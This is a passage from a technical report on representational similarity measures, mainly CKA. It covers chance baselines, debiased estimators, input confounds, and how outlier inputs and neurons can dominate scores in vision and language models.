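The average CKA between two layers after their inputs are randomly re-paired can be calculated exactly, without any assumption about the distribution of the activations. Let K and L be the centred Gram matrices of the two layers. Re-pairing the inputs of the second layer reorders the rows and columns of L in the same way, which changes neither its norm nor the sum of its diagonal entries, written tr(L). The average then follows in four steps.

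1. A diagonal entry of the shuffled L is on average tr(L)/n.
2. Each row of a centred Gram matrix adds up to zero, so the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal add up to −tr(L). Each is on average −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)).
3. Multiplying these averages by the matching entries of K and adding up gives tr(K)tr(L)/n + tr(K)tr(L)/(n(n − 1)), which equals tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1).
4. CKA divides this by ‖K‖‖L‖. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues and the squared norm is the sum of their squares, so tr(K)/‖K‖ is the square root of the effective dimension.

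With γ for the effective dimension, the chance baseline is

√(γ_K γ_L) / (n − 1)

*From Plato to Aristotle* gives the formula in this form and traces it to 1990s work on the RV coefficient, an older statistic identical to linear CKA.

The four photographs from the start of the report are few enough to check the baseline by hand. Both layers have an effective dimension of 1.47, so the baseline is 1.47/3 = 0.49. Re-pairing the photographs in all 24 possible orders gives CKA scores from 0.06 to 1, with an average of 0.49. With so few inputs, a layer scores about half the maximum, on average, against a copy of itself with the photographs in random order.

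In a more realistic case, with 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 50 and 100, the baseline is about 0.07. If the larger network had an effective dimension of 800 instead, the baseline would be about 0.20. So one unrelated network can score almost three times as high as another because its activity is spread over more directions.

The formula also gives the baseline for CCA. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the effective dimension equals the width and the CKA baseline of whitened layers is √(p₁p₂)/(n − 1). Kornblith and colleagues found that the mean squared canonical correlation is √(p₂/p₁) times the whitened CKA, so its baseline is again p₂/(n − 1). The baseline of 0.41 therefore holds for any activations in which the neurons are linearly independent, not only Gaussian ones.

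Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder. Their derivation assumes that neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each entry in the table of covariances between two unrelated layers then has an expected square of 1/(n − 1), so the expected squares in a table with d rows and e columns add up to de/(n − 1). Under this assumption, a layer's effective dimension equals its width, but in trained networks it is often much smaller. A layer with 4,096 neurons and an effective dimension of 50 has the same baseline as a layer of 50 uncorrelated neurons. Researchers therefore need the effective dimension, not just the width, to estimate how much of a CKA score is due to chance. They can compute it from the same Gram matrix as CKA.

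Gröger and colleagues report that the baseline for Procrustes scores also grows with the ratio of network width to number of inputs. The chance level of mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), which does not grow with this ratio.

### Random and shuffled controls

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) measures CKA between unrelated matrices of random numbers. It compares one matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

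An approximation from earlier work predicts that two random matrices will have a CKA of 0.07 when one has 10 columns, 0.50 when it has 1,024 and 0.71 when it has 250,000. The score levels off there because the other matrix, the reference, keeps its 1,024 columns. If both had 250,000 columns, the predicted score would be above 0.99.

They then turned to a comparison that researchers actually make, between image-recognition networks and human brains. The brain data came from two sources. Three people had looked at 720 kinds of object in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow, and three had looked at 1,854 kinds during MEG, which measures magnetic fields at the scalp. The networks were ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and CORnet-S, whose design imitates the visual system. Murphy and colleagues computed CKA under three conditions:

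- with brain responses and network activations correctly paired;
- with the rows of the brain data shuffled, so that each image was paired with the response to some other image;
- with random numbers in place of the brain data.

Ordinary CKA was high even for the random numbers. With real brain data it rose from the early to the late layers of both networks, but it rose in the same way after shuffling, so the rise alone isn't evidence about vision. For fMRI the correct pairing scored slightly higher than the shuffled one, and for MEG the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI. It showed no alignment for MEG.

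Murphy and colleagues conclude that ordinary CKA has two components, one that depends on the general structure of brain data and one that depends on the images. The baseline formula describes the first component more precisely. The average shuffled score depends only on the number of inputs and the two effective dimensions, which shuffling doesn't change. Since the brain data were the same for every layer, the rise must have come from the effective dimension of the network layers. The formula also shows why random data are a worse control than shuffled data. Random data usually have a different effective dimension from the activations they replace, so their score estimates the wrong baseline.

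Comparing one small network with several larger ones has the same design as this experiment, with the small network in place of the brain. A rising score is evidence of growing similarity only if it rises faster than the shuffled score.

Shuffling can also be turned into a correction that works for any index. Gröger and colleagues re-pair the inputs 200 times, compute the score each time, and take as a threshold τ the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

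max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

where s is the observed score and s_max the highest possible one. If the threshold is 0.20, a CKA of 0.50 becomes 0.30/0.80 ≈ 0.38, and anything below 0.20 becomes 0. In simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths of 128 to 2,048, raw scores of independent activations drifted upwards with the ratio of width to inputs, and calibrated scores stayed at zero. The rate of false positives stayed at or below 5%, and for CKA the result closely matched that of the debiasing formula. When researchers report the highest score over many pairs of layers, the re-pairing has to repeat that search as well.

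### Debiased CKA

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, which contribute tr(K)tr(L)/n in the third step of the derivation, all but 1/n of the total. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's representation with itself. It is never negative, so the two diagonals always agree in sign, even when the networks have nothing in common.

The estimator that Song and colleagues published therefore leaves the diagonal out. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 stand for a column of ones, so that 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all entries of K̃. The estimate of HSIC is

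(1 / (n(n − 3))) × [ tr(K̃L̃) − (2/(n − 2)) 1ᵀK̃L̃1 + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) ]

The first term in the brackets compares the two networks over pairs of distinct inputs. The other two terms account for centring, again without using any input twice.

The networks A and B from the previous section, with activations u1, u2 and 3u1, u2, u3 on eight photographs, make a convenient example. All eight photographs have the same length within each network, and in that case the estimator reduces to subtracting the chance expectation from each of the three sums in CKA:

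(10 − 22/7) / √((2 − 4/7)(83 − 121/7)) ≈ 0.71

The 22 is the product of the two traces, 2 and 11, and 4 and 121 are their squares. Debiasing lowers CKA by 0.07 from its ordinary value of 0.78. This is less than the chance baseline of √(2 × 1.46)/7 ≈ 0.24 because debiasing shrinks the denominator as well as the numerator.

*From Plato to Aristotle* proves that under random re-pairing debiased CKA averages exactly zero, and that the average of its square is

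2 / (n(n − 3))

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal of each network's Gram matrix and adjusts the other entries so that every row sums to zero, which leaves n(n − 3)/2 free values for n inputs. The score is the cosine between the two resulting matrices. The squared cosine between unrelated directions averages one over the number of dimensions, so unrelated networks typically score about 0.0014 in magnitude with 1,024 inputs, 0.014 with 100 and 0.22 with eight. The networks' width and effective dimension don't affect this. Two comparisons that use the same number of inputs therefore have the same average and spread by chance, as a comparison across network sizes requires.

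The formula describes re-pairings of one fixed set of inputs between unrelated networks, so it doesn't show how precise a given score is. To find out how much the score of two related networks would change with different inputs, a researcher has to draw new inputs. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and is undefined when a layer's estimated similarity with itself is not positive.

### Sampled neurons

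The debiased estimator can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show this for the case in which the recorded neurons are a random sample from a larger population. Two different samples of neurons have independent sampling errors, which cancel on average in the numerator of CKA. In the denominator, each sample is compared with itself, so its errors coincide and add up. The denominator is then too large and the score too small. If Q is the number of recorded neurons and γ the effective dimension of the full population, debiased CKA is on average the true value multiplied by roughly

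1 / √((1 + (γ_A − 1)/Q_A)(1 + (γ_B − 1)/Q_B))

The factor doesn't depend on how similar the populations are. It is 0.84 for effective dimensions of 100 and samples of 256 and 4,096 neurons, so two perfectly aligned populations would score 0.84. Chun and colleagues simulated two populations with the same true 300-dimensional representation. For samples of 200 neurons from each, the formula predicts a score of 0.40 instead of 1, and the simulated scores followed the predictions.

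Their estimator leaves out products in which a neuron is paired with itself, just as Song's leaves out products in which an input is paired with itself, and it recovered values close to 1 even from small samples. These HSIC estimates are unbiased, but CKA remains slightly biased because it is a ratio with a square root in it. Averaging the HSIC estimates from N independent trials before taking the ratio makes the remaining bias shrink in proportion to 1/N.

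Whether to apply this correction when comparing a small and a large artificial network depends, as it did for effective dimension, on whether the narrow layer counts as a sample. If the layer is complete, the correction would overstate the similarity. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected scores seems safest, because the gap between them, up to 0.16 in the example above, is about as large as many differences that researchers interpret.

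### Agreement that comes from the inputs

Two unrelated networks can score as highly similar because they saw the same inputs, and neither debiasing nor shuffling corrects for this. Shuffling breaks every link between their activations, including links that exist only because both networks saw the same photographs. A score above the shuffled baseline therefore shows that both networks respond to something in the inputs, but not that they learned anything in common.

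Untrained networks are the clearest case. Suppose an untrained linear layer multiplies X, the table of raw inputs with one row per input, by a matrix W of independent random weights with mean zero. The layer's Gram matrix is XWWᵀXᵀ. On average, WWᵀ is proportional to the identity matrix, so the Gram matrix is proportional to XXᵀ, the Gram matrix of the inputs. The wider the layer, the closer it comes to this average. Two wide untrained layers therefore have nearly the same Gram matrix, even though neither has learned anything.

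The sampling formula of Chun and colleagues can be used to predict how similar two untrained linear layers will look, because each simulated neuron in their test also computed a random weighted sum of the inputs. For inputs with an effective dimension of 20, two layers of 64 neurons should get a debiased CKA of about 0.77. A layer of 256 neurons compared with one of 4,096 should get about 0.96. Untrained linear layers become more similar as they grow, and debiasing doesn't change that because their Gram matrices really are alike.

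The evidence is more reassuring for deep networks with nonlinear layers, which distort the inputs more. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a set of similar images in a hundred classes, and found that the early layers of the two kinds of network were much more similar to each other than to those of untrained networks. An untrained network is a stricter control than shuffled data because it keeps the inputs and removes only the learning.

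They also checked whether the scores were high because the networks grouped images by class in the same way. Two networks that both cluster ships apart from frogs will have similar Gram matrices even if they recognise ships in different ways. They computed CKA within each CIFAR-10 class, and the average was similar to CKA on all images together, so shared classes did not fully explain the scores for those networks. But images within a class still differ in brightness, background and colour, and two networks can represent those differences similarly without having learned to.

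The example of A and B shows how much a shared grouping can contribute to a similarity score. Shuffling the eight photographs only within the animals and within the vehicles keeps the grouping and removes everything else the two networks might share. The table gives the exact averages over all such shuffles.

| Pairing of the photographs | CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.71 |
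| Shuffled within animals and within vehicles | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Shuffled freely | 0.24 | 0 |

Judged by the free shuffle, the whole debiased score of 0.71 is genuine. But A and B would still score 0.64 if all they shared was separating animals from vehicles, and only 0.07 comes from their agreement about day and night. Gröger and colleagues mention restricted shuffles of this kind because the guarantees of their calibration fail when inputs come in groups. The same shuffles also show how much of a score a known grouping accounts for.

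### Confounded inputs

A more serious problem arises when two properties of the inputs are correlated. Suppose the layers being compared have one neuron each, which responds to animals in one network and to grass in the other. If every animal in the test set stands on grass and every vehicle on asphalt, the two neurons have identical activations and CKA is 1. For layers of one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the neurons' activations, so it changes with the test set even when the networks stay the same. If subject and ground match in this way in only 90% of the photographs, with as many animals as vehicles and as much grass as asphalt, the correlation is 0.8 and CKA is 0.64. If all four combinations are equally common, CKA is 0.

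In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the misleadingly high score a mimic effect, and its dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect. Their argument about RSA applies unchanged to CKA, because CKA also compares two tables of similarities between inputs.

Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane. One system represents two points as similar when they are close together, and the other when the angle between them, as seen from the origin, is small. In one dataset, the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart in both distance and angle, and the two systems' similarity tables correlate strongly. In the other, the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are equally far apart but in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation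 is low.

Dujmović and colleagues did the same with deep networks. They trained an image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes. They then added one coloured pixel to every image, at a position that identified the image's class, and chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the first network. Networks trained on these images classified perfectly with the pixel and near chance without it, so they had learned little besides the pixel. The first network was equally accurate with and without the pixel.

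On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. On images without it, the score was low. The score was also much lower for networks whose pixel positions didn't match the class distances, although these networks relied on a pixel just as heavily.

The same effect appeared in comparisons with brains. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. They placed a 5 × 5 pixel patch in each image, in positions that followed the monkeys' responses to eight categories. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the RSA score of a network trained on a large collection of natural images and on the pictures shown to the monkeys.

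These pixel positions were all reverse-engineered from the system to be imitated, which wouldn't happen by accident. The last study partly answers this objection, because its pixel positions came only from the ordinary hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near each other and far from inanimate ones, and faces near other faces. Networks that relied on those pixels matched the human brain recordings as well as a normally trained network did, and networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. Dogs and cats are alike in shape, colour and texture, so any of these properties could produce the same broad pattern of similarities.

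Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they added the confounds by hand, and that their results don't show whether existing datasets contain them or whether published scores depend on them. They do show that two systems can score as highly similar while using entirely different properties of the input. For some purposes that difference may not matter. On one philosophical view, a representation consists only of the relations between the things it represents, so two systems with the same similarity table represent the world alike by definition. But the table changes with the test set, so a claim about two networks in general can't rest on a table from one test set.

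Some researchers recommend varied datasets, controlled experiments and several complementary methods, including CCA and CKA alongside RSA. But using more indices doesn't help if the data is confounded. In photographs where animals and grass always appear together, a neuron that detects animals and one that detects grass can have identical activations, so every index gives them its highest score. Distinguishing them requires photographs in which one appears without the other, such as animals on asphalt.

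### Subtracting the inputs

Where the similarity between inputs can be measured, it can be subtracted. Cui and colleagues proposed this in 2022, in the form of a regression that removes the effects of shared input statistics from RSA and CKA, as Gröger and colleagues summarise it. The simplest regression of this kind starts from the centred Gram matrix M of the raw inputs. It finds the multiple of M that comes closest to the Gram matrix of the first network and subtracts it, does the same for the second network, and takes the cosine between the two remainders. If c is the CKA between the networks, and a and b are the CKA of each network with the raw inputs, the adjusted score is

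(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose each network has a CKA of 0.8 with the inputs. If the networks have a CKA of 0.64 with each other, the adjusted score is 0, and the inputs account for all of their agreement. If they have a CKA of 0.8 with each other, the adjusted score is 0.16/0.36 ≈ 0.44.

The adjustment depends on a good choice of M. For images, the obvious choice is similarity between pixels, which hardly reflects whether two photographs both show animals, and for sentences there is no obvious choice. The adjustment can also remove too much. If training taught both networks to preserve some aspect of the inputs, the regression removes that along with the input structure. It also can't separate properties that always occur together. On the photographs where every animal stands on grass, a Gram matrix based on the ground is the same as one based on the subject, so subtracting it leaves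 nothing of either network to compare.

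## How can a few inputs or neurons decide the score?

CKA adds up products of Gram matrix entries, and a few very large entries can account for most of the sum. Each input's diagonal entry is its squared distance from the mean. If an input lies ten times as far out as the others, its diagonal entry is 100 times the usual size. If this happens in both networks, the product of the two entries is 10,000 times the usual size. One input in a thousand can therefore outweigh all the others. A neuron with unusually variable activations can have a similar effect.

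### One distant input

Suppose two unrelated layers each have an effective dimension of 100 on the same 1,000 inputs, with activations scaled so that every input lies at distance 1 from the mean. The diagonal entries of each Gram matrix then add up to 1,000, and the squares of all its entries add up to 1,000²/100 = 10,000. The products of matching entries in the two matrices add up to about 1,000, nearly all of it from the diagonals, because the off-diagonal products cancel out. CKA is therefore about 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, which is the chance baseline.

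Now move one input out to distance r in both layers. Its diagonal entry becomes r², which adds r⁴ to the numerator and r⁴ to each layer's sum of squares. Its entries with the other 999 inputs also grow. They add about 18r² to each sum of squares but nothing, on average, to the numerator, because they are unrelated in the two layers. The score becomes roughly

(1,000 + r⁴) / (10,000 + 18r² + r⁴)

At r = 10 this is 11,000/21,800 ≈ 0.50, even though the layers have nothing in common on the other 999 inputs. The table's last column shows the opposite case, which starts from two copies of one layer and moves the input in only one of them.

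| Distance of the outlier | Unrelated layers, outlier in both | Identical layers, outlier in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

Shuffling doesn't reveal the problem. The outlier lowers each layer's effective dimension from 100 to about 55, so the chance baseline falls to 0.06 and a score of 0.50 looks even more convincing. The outlier supplies about half of a layer's sum of squares when its distance is near √n/γ^¼, where n is the number of inputs and γ is the effective dimension without the outlier. That distance is 10 here and would be 32 with 10,000 inputs. The outlier affects Procrustes less because Procrustes uses distances squared rather than raised to the fourth power. At distance 10, the outlier can raise the Procrustes cosine by at most 0.09.

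Debiased CKA omits the diagonal, so a single outlier has little effect on it. At distance 10 it averages zero for the unrelated layers and is about 0.93 for the identical ones. But groups of outliers can still distort it. Suppose two inputs lie at distance 10 in the same direction as each other, in both layers. Their inner product is 100 in each layer and lies off the diagonal, so debiased CKA includes it and scores the otherwise unrelated layers about 0.6.

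*Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) describes a strong diagonal effect in a comparison of two language models. The researchers tried to improve GPT-2 Small by training its blocks of layers to have a high CKA with blocks of the larger, already trained GPT-2 Large. The small model's blocks scored 0.98 while their weights were still random, so training could barely raise the score. A few entries in the Gram matrices were far larger than the rest, and the researchers identified them as inputs compared with themselves. They switched to debiased CKA for this pair, although in their other experiments it was no better than ordinary CKA as a training target, and sometimes worse.

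### Block structure in wide and deep networks

Groups of outliers can affect a whole heatmap of similarity scores. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA between every pair of layers within ResNets of different depths and widths. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. The heatmaps of small networks showed a fine checkerboard. Those of wide or deep networks showed a large bright square, which they called the block structure, because many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation. The block structure depends on the size of the network relative to its training data, since narrower networks also developed it when they had fewer training images.

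Inside the block, the first principal component held most of the variance. When one component dominates both layers, CKA is close to the squared cosine between the two leading components. Removing the first component nearly eliminated the block. Nguyen and colleagues had used the debiased estimator, so the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices cannot explain the block.

They then compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Layers outside the block were fairly similar across these networks, and also across networks of different widths and depths when the layers were at the same relative depth. Layers inside the block were very different from one network to the next.

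Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found the explanation in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* by projecting each test image onto the leading component. Most projections were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images that produced these large projections looked alike, with blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another with the same architecture. A solid blue image, made by repeating one pixel from a blue-background photograph, activated the first network even more strongly than the photograph did.

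Nguyen and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the largest projections, and the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. So two large networks can have a low CKA mainly because one places images with blue backgrounds far from all the others and the other does the same with white backgrounds. Comparing a small network without dominant images to a large one with them is the one-sided case in the table above, and this alone may lower the score as width increases.

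The large network really does have dominant images, and the low score correctly reflects this, but it doesn't show that the networks arrange the other 90% of the images differently. This dominance doesn't seem necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the first component held more than 20% of the variance. The penalty removed the block, made networks from different starting weights more alike, and left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. On CIFAR-100, for example, the accuracy of one network with 224 layers went from 74.0% to 75.2%. They caution that such a penalty may also change other things about a network, and that they studied large networks trained on small datasets.

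Changing the kernel doesn't solve the problem. The cosine kernel ignores the magnitude of an input's activations, but the activations of dominant images point in similar directions, so it still separates these images from the rest as a group. The RBF kernel makes each dominant image dissimilar to every other image, including the other dominant ones. In narrow, shallow networks, the choice of kernel made little difference, which agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' earlier finding. In wide and deep networks, the heatmaps differed considerably between kernels until Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant images.

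### Moving a group of inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, give a theorem that covers both single outliers and groups. Start with a centred activation matrix X. Choose a subset S that contains a fraction ρ of the inputs, and shift all the inputs outside S by the same distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the shifted version approaches

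(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of S‖² / average of ‖x‖²) × √γ

where γ is the effective dimension of X. The direction of the shift doesn't matter. This is because, for large c, the shifted Gram matrix records little except which inputs moved together, and the limit measures how strongly the original layer already separated the same two groups.

The small layer from the start of the report has the activations (6, 3) for the cat, (6, −3) for the dog, (−6, 3) for the car and (−6, −3) for the truck. If both vehicles move away together, the mean of the two animals is (6, 0), and the limit is 1 × 36/45 × 1.21 ≈ 0.97. The score barely falls because the layer already separated vehicles from animals. If the dog and the car move away together, the mean of the cat and the truck is zero, so the limit is also zero. For a single input among 1,000, at the usual distance from the mean and with an effective dimension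 of 100, the limit is about 0.01. The scores in the last column of the table are falling toward that value.

These shifts may have no effect on what the network does. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the shift, that layer's neurons receive the same input as before. The shift can also leave the classes just as easy to separate. Davari and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary separates S from the other inputs, the others can always move in some direction without crossing the boundary or narrowing the gap, and CKA still falls to the limit.

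They first tested this on artificial points, drawing 10,000 from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube next to it, then moving the second cube away. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11, since the gap between the cubes was a tiny part of the original variance. RBF CKA dropped in the same way at wider bandwidths. With σ at 0.2 of the median distance it didn't change, but Kornblith and colleagues had found this setting less accurate at identifying matching layers.

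Davari and colleagues next tested a real nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They took its activations for 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output and fitted linear boundaries that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations soon fell to about 0, although the same linear classifier still classified more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. Moving a single image could also bring CKA close to 0, but the image had to move much farther.

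Davari and colleagues also found high scores between networks that had learned different things. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and another with random labels, which it could only memorize, and left a third untrained. The early layers of the first network had high CKA with those of the other two, although their filters looked completely different and linear classifiers trained on the layers differed in accuracy. So the clear contrast between trained and untrained networks that Kornblith and colleagues reported doesn't always appear, and researchers have to check for it each time.

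### Networks trained to show a chosen map

In their last experiment, Davari and colleagues tested how much a network's CKA scores can change while its accuracy stays the same. They continued training a trained network with a two-part loss. The first part penalized any departure from the original network's outputs. The second compared the network's CKA map, the table of scores between its layers, with a target map they had chosen. The training procedure reduced the weight on the second part whenever validation accuracy fell too far.

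| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy, linear CKA (%) | Accuracy, RBF CKA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| First and last layer as similar as possible | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4 | 84.3 |

They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, using networks with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the version with all layers as similar as possible, a plot of the last hidden layer showed that training had moved part of one class far away from everything else. The training objective did not explicitly require this shift, which is the kind the theorem describes.

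The most relevant test for comparisons across sizes used 34-layer ResNets with two, four and five times the standard width. Davari and colleagues trained each one to copy the CKA map of the standard-width network. The structures typical of wide networks disappeared from the maps, while accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the standard width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. A wide network's CKA map can therefore be made to look like a narrow network's with almost no effect on accuracy.

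This result rules out inferring a network's performance from its CKA map, but it doesn't show that the maps of ordinary networks are arbitrary. Ordinary training has no term that rewards a particular map, and the researchers write that applications may often not involve the shifts they studied. Networks with similar accuracy can also behave differently, since they can make the same number of errors on different images. The result is still a reason for caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many models that people download.

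### Outlier neurons in language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers usually treat each token as one input. Some neurons in these models have much larger activations than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four language models with 768 neurons per layer and measured how much each neuron contributes to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of one model, XLNet, a single neuron accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity. In the final layer, its mean activation was 180, while the other neurons averaged about zero.

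CKA centres the columns, which removes a large constant activation but not large variation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for large variation too. They removed the neuron that contributed most, recomputed the similarities, and measured how much of the variance in the old values the new ones explained. The new values explained 3% of the variance in XLNet's final layer and 5% in BERT's next-to-last layer. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% with one neuron removed and 23% with three removed.

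An outlier neuron's effect on CKA depends on its share s of the layer's variance. If the other neurons have an effective dimension γ, the outlier contributes s² to the sum of squares and the others contribute (1 − s)²/γ. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest neuron held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and describes this as moderate. But with s = 0.09 and γ = 100, the two contributions are 0.0081 and 0.0083, so one neuron supplies about half of the total.

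If the outlier neurons of a small and a large model respond to the same tokens, the two models would score about 0.5 even if they had nothing else in common. The score would be 0.8 if the outlier neurons' share were 17%, and only 0.01 if their share were 1%. If the models agreed in everything except their outlier neurons, the score would fall from 1 to about 0.5.

A score decided by a few neurons might reflect little of what the models do. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The neurons that dominated similarity were not the ones that affected predictions most, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The dominant neurons were strongly correlated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Two models could therefore get a high similarity score because both have a neuron that responds to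 punctuation.

### Very large activations at the first token

Language models also produce extreme activations at particular tokens, often the first in a text, which Sun and colleagues described in 2024 as massive activations. Since every text has a first token, these outliers recur throughout the data. Suppose a researcher compares two unrelated models on every token of a set of 128-token texts. In each model, the first token always lies in the same direction and ten times as far out as the others, and the other tokens have an effective dimension of 100. CKA is then about 0.96. Debiasing hardly changes this, because the agreement is between the first tokens of different texts.

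*Wiring Beats Blending* (Yenugula, 2026) compared two sizes of the Pythia language model, with 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters, on all tokens of 500 such texts. Ordinary CKA averaged 0.88 between corresponding layers, but it was so close to 1 across the middle layers that Yenugula based the claim of similarity on a different measure. Yenugula doesn't attribute these high values to first tokens, but repeating the calculation without those tokens would be an easy way to test whether they contribute.

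Averaging over the tokens of a text doesn't remove the problem. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that the averaged activations of almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1, because the first token dominated the average. He then excluded that token for the three models that read text from left to right, and compared one of them, Qwen2-0.5B, with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. The table gives the scores for middle layers.

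| Index | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |

CKA and Procrustes rate the untrained models as far more alike than the trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large neurons in the trained models, but he didn't test this by removing them. The small number of inputs may also contribute. The comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts, and with so few inputs, the diagonal of the similarity matrices alone can push ordinary CKA close to 1 if the untrained models give every word its own direction. Debiased CKA would help to separate the two causes.

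Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap did better here, and a single distant input can hardly affect it, because each input counts equally in the average. Outlier neurons can still affect it, because a neuron that determines most of the distance between tokens also determines which tokens are neighbours.

### What the remedies discard

The most direct remedy is to drop the outlying inputs. This works with any index and keeps it invariant to rotation. But the comparison then ignores how the networks process those inputs, which could include tokens that matter for safety. Dominant inputs also differ between networks, so the researcher has to drop every input that is dominant in at least one of them.

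Normalizing every input's activations to the same length eliminates the effect of one distant input. It also nearly eliminates the effect of the first tokens in the example above, which are only one input in 128. It works less well for large groups. In one wide network that Nguyen and colleagues examined, 14 of the 128 images in a batch were dominant. If two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 100 both set the same 14 images apart, CKA would still be about 0.5 after normalization. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that centring and normalization consistently raise the similarity between models, but a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. Normalization also discards any information that a network encodes in the length of its activations.

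Clipping limits extreme values but keeps the input. *Back into Plato's Cave* follows Huh and colleagues in normalizing each input and then capping the activations at a threshold set by their 0.95 quantile before finding nearest neighbours. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* caps the five neurons with the highest variance at three standard deviations from the mean. After clipping, one can still tell that an activation was large, but not how large. Choosing the threshold takes judgment, and a low one also distorts ordinary activations.

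Other remedies change or remove whole neurons. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) deleted the five neurons with the highest variance before computing CKA between two versions of the same model's activations. A fixed number is harder to justify when the models differ in size, since five neurons are 2% of a layer with 256 neurons and 0.1% of one with 4,096. The deleted neurons may also be useful to the model. According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), outlier neurons favour frequent tokens, which would help a language model predict the next word.

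Timkey and van Schijndel instead standardized each neuron to mean zero and equal variance. Cosine similarities between words then agreed better with human judgments. However, standardizing gives a neuron that contains only noise as much weight as any other. Like every remedy that acts on single neurons, it also makes the score depend on the choice of axes. If a rotation spread one outlier neuron over a hundred ordinary-looking ones, CKA would not change, but there would be no extreme neuron left to delete or clip.

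The choice of remedy can determine whether networks appear to become more or less alike as they grow, so a single preprocessed score isn't enough. Researchers can report the score before and after each remedy, and also after dropping the 1% of inputs that lie farthest out. If these scores differ widely, a small part of the data determines the result, and the next step is to look at those inputs.

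## Which differences between networks does a high score hide?

Even without outliers, CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which the activations vary most. Two networks can therefore score close to 1 while differing in a lower-variance direction that one of them uses to make its decisions.

Kornblith and colleagues' formula for CKA as a sum over principal components shows how quickly a direction's influence falls with its variance. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the first network's centred Gram matrix. Each has an eigenvector uᵢ, a pattern of length 1 over the inputs. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for the second network. Then

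CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

The squared overlap ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 when the two components vary across the inputs in the same way and 0 when they are uncorrelated. The formula multiplies each overlap by both eigenvalues, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance in both networks has a hundredth of the influence on the score.

### Deleting a direction

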